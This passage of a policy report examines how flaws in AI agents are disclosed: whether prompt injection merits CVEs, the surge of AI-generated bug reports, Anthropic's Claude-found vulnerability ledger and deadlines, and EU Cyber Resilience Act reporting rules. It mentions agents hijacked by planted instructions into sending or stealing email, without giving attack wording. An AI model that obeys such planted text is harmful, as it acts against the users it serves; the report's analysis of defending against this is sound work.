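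### Numbered bugs and model tendencies

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a reasonable case against giving a CVE to every successful injection. It proposes judging a flaw in a model by whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE to help users fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, because attacks such as adversarial prompts work on models in general. Its main exception is a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, since users can identify and replace that particular file.

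A CVE for the Claude Code flaw can list 2.1.163 as the version to install, but a CVE for a model's tendency to follow planted text would have to list nearly every model as affected and could not list a fixed version. Scanners would keep warning about a problem nobody could fix, and users would probably learn to ignore the warnings. If the CVE instead covered one attack's wording, a small change to the text might require another CVE.

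This argument is weaker when one model is much more resistant than its predecessor. A notice recommending the newer model could help users, even if some attacks still worked. But attack success rates vary so much between tests that issuers would struggle to agree on how low a rate counts as a fix. A vendor could publish the rates in a system card without a CVE.

NVIDIA makes AI models, so it has an interest in not having CVEs assigned to them, but its position fits the CVE rules fairly well. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a draft guide from the programme's AI working group on when problems such as prompt injection should receive a CVE. Like NVIDIA, the group considered most of these problems to be in applications rather than models.

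A vendor could use this reasoning to wrongly dismiss a flaw in the application. An agent that sends email without asking for confirmation has a faulty safeguard, whatever caused the model to send it. The Claude Code record handles this well by listing the attacker's ability to add untrusted text as a condition of the attack and describing the overly broad permission as the flaw. Users got a fixed version without anyone having to settle whether prompt injection itself is a vulnerability.

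### More reports than people can check

GitHub had issued more than 7,000 CVE numbers in 2026 by early August, according to Cybersecurity Dive. GitHub's Madison Ficorilli believed this was an annual record for any issuer. CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. Many participants at a July event reported sharply higher workloads, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

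Some of the extra reports describe real flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of high-severity and critical CVEs in June was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws autonomously. These figures cover all software, so they don't show how many reports concern agents, but reviewers have to divide their time between flaws in agents and all the others.

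Ficorilli said inaccurate AI-generated reports flooded software maintainers in the first four months of 2026. Reports from newer models were then mostly valid, but the remaining errors became harder to recognise. Some maintainers found it easier to fix a supposed flaw than to prove it wasn't real. Prompt injections that work only some of the time could be especially time-consuming to check.

Google had a worse experience with its open-source bounty, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October. Google said the vast majority of the automated submissions were invalid. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ficorilli, since a programme that pays for reports may attract more people who submit whatever a model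 produces.

The freeze does not affect reports submitted before October, and Google still pays for security improvements to its open-source projects through a separate programme. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but has not said when the freeze will end.

It is unclear how much the freeze affects agent tools. Gemini CLI is open source, but its CVE record lists Google Cloud as the vendor, and Google may still accept reports about some Cloud projects through its Cloud bounty. Markovic does not mention Gemini CLI or any other agent. A report about a hijacked browser agent would most likely go to Google's AI bounty, which is a different programme.

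### Anthropic's reports to other developers

Anthropic also sends many reports. It uses Claude to look for flaws in open-source software and publishes a dashboard and ledger of the results (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares the November figures with those from May, which come from Callahan and from Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
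|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic calls the 5,087 flaws "disclosed", meaning reported to maintainers rather than made public (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Outside security firms had checked 1,862 of them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without that check and warns that some may be false positives.

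Between May and November, Claude found about four new possible flaws for every one that Anthropic reported. Anthropic says human review is the main bottleneck. The firms that reviewed the findings rejected about 6% of those they checked, so the backlog probably contains many real flaws.

The 12% figure understates how many of the reported flaws maintainers will eventually fix. Some reports went out only days before the November count, and Anthropic can count only the patches it knows about. But it counts any patch that appears after its report, so the total may include fixes that maintainers were already preparing.

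Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, criticised the ledger about three weeks after its launch in May. The ledger still listed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 published advisories. Ten flaws had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication, and another 168 would reach it within a month. All 27 fixed flaws had CVEs, but the ledger linked to only 14 of the CVEs. It also gave severity ratings without the measurements behind them.

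Some improvements followed this criticism, which may have prompted them. The dashboard now lists a FreeBSD flaw that Garrity had found missing, as well as many more CVE numbers. Garrity also considered the policy contradictory, because it promised details after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, but elsewhere said Anthropic would wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Both statements can be true if the first details are brief, but a maintainer could easily misread them.

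Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces its 90-day deadline with shorter ones for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will aim to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or sooner if a patch appears. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

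None of this shows how quickly Anthropic fixes its own agents. The patches depend on the maintainers of 680 projects, some of them volunteers, whereas Anthropic pays its own engineers and can change its servers without waiting for anyone else. Many of the published flaws are also memory errors, which have little in common with a model obeying a hostile web page. To judge Anthropic's speed, an outsider would need the dates of the reports it receives, its decisions and the fixes it releases, but the ledger covers none of these. *Anthropic Vulnerabilities*, from the data aggregator RadicalNotion.AI, counts five CVEs in Anthropic's products with a public exploit, but the count doesn't show how long the fixes took.

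The policy reveals a double standard. Anthropic gives other developers a date after which it will publish the flaws it reports to them, but its rules for researchers who report flaws in Claude contain no such date. If researchers could apply Anthropic's 2027 deadlines to Anthropic, they could publish an unfixed high-severity flaw after 30 days. Manifold scored the forged click as high-severity and waited at least 47 days to publish it.

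### The duty to report exploited flaws

The European Union now requires vendors to report some flaws. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes the Cyber Resilience Act as a change from mainly voluntary disclosure to legal obligations. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as planned. The Act's other product requirements follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

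A manufacturer must report a flaw if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it on someone's system without permission. The manufacturer must also report severe security incidents that affect its products. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains the reporting process, which has three deadlines for an exploited flaw.

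1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about it.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available.

The reports go to ENISA and a national incident response team at the same time, through an online platform. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the platform was live by 14 September. The provision quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) requires only a report to the authorities, although the article calls the notification a public report. The Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users. The national team normally shares the report with its counterparts in other countries, though the European Commission says the team can delay this in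 exceptional cases for security reasons.

These reporting duties would not cover most of the attacks so far, because researchers carried them out on their own accounts. A vendor could receive a complete demonstration of an attack that steals email and have no duty to report it to the authorities until there was evidence of a criminal using the flaw. The Act's reporting rules also set no deadline for fixing the flaw, so a slow fix only delays the final report.

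Whether the Act covers a hosted agent depends on how the vendor supplies it. The Act applies to software and hardware products, and to remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and the product needs to perform one of its functions. Claude Code, Claude in Chrome and the ChatGPT desktop app are installed programs, so they probably qualify, along with the servers that run their models. An agent available only through a website is probably outside the Act, but may fall under another EU law, NIS2, which requires cloud providers to report significant incidents rather than individual flaws. Vendors that offer the same agent through a website and an app could find the boundary hard to draw.

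The Act's definition of a vulnerability may also be broader than the one vendors use to assign CVEs. It includes a "susceptibility" that a cyber threat can exploit, which could describe a model's tendency to follow planted instructions. A vendor might then have to report criminals' use of an injection to the authorities even if it had refused to give the flaw a CVE. Regulators have not yet settled this question.

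The duty will be hard to enforce for hijacked agents in any case, because the 24 hours begin only when the vendor learns of the exploitation. Victims and websites may not notice a hijacking, so the vendor may have to search its own records for reliable evidence, and a more careful search will give it more to report.
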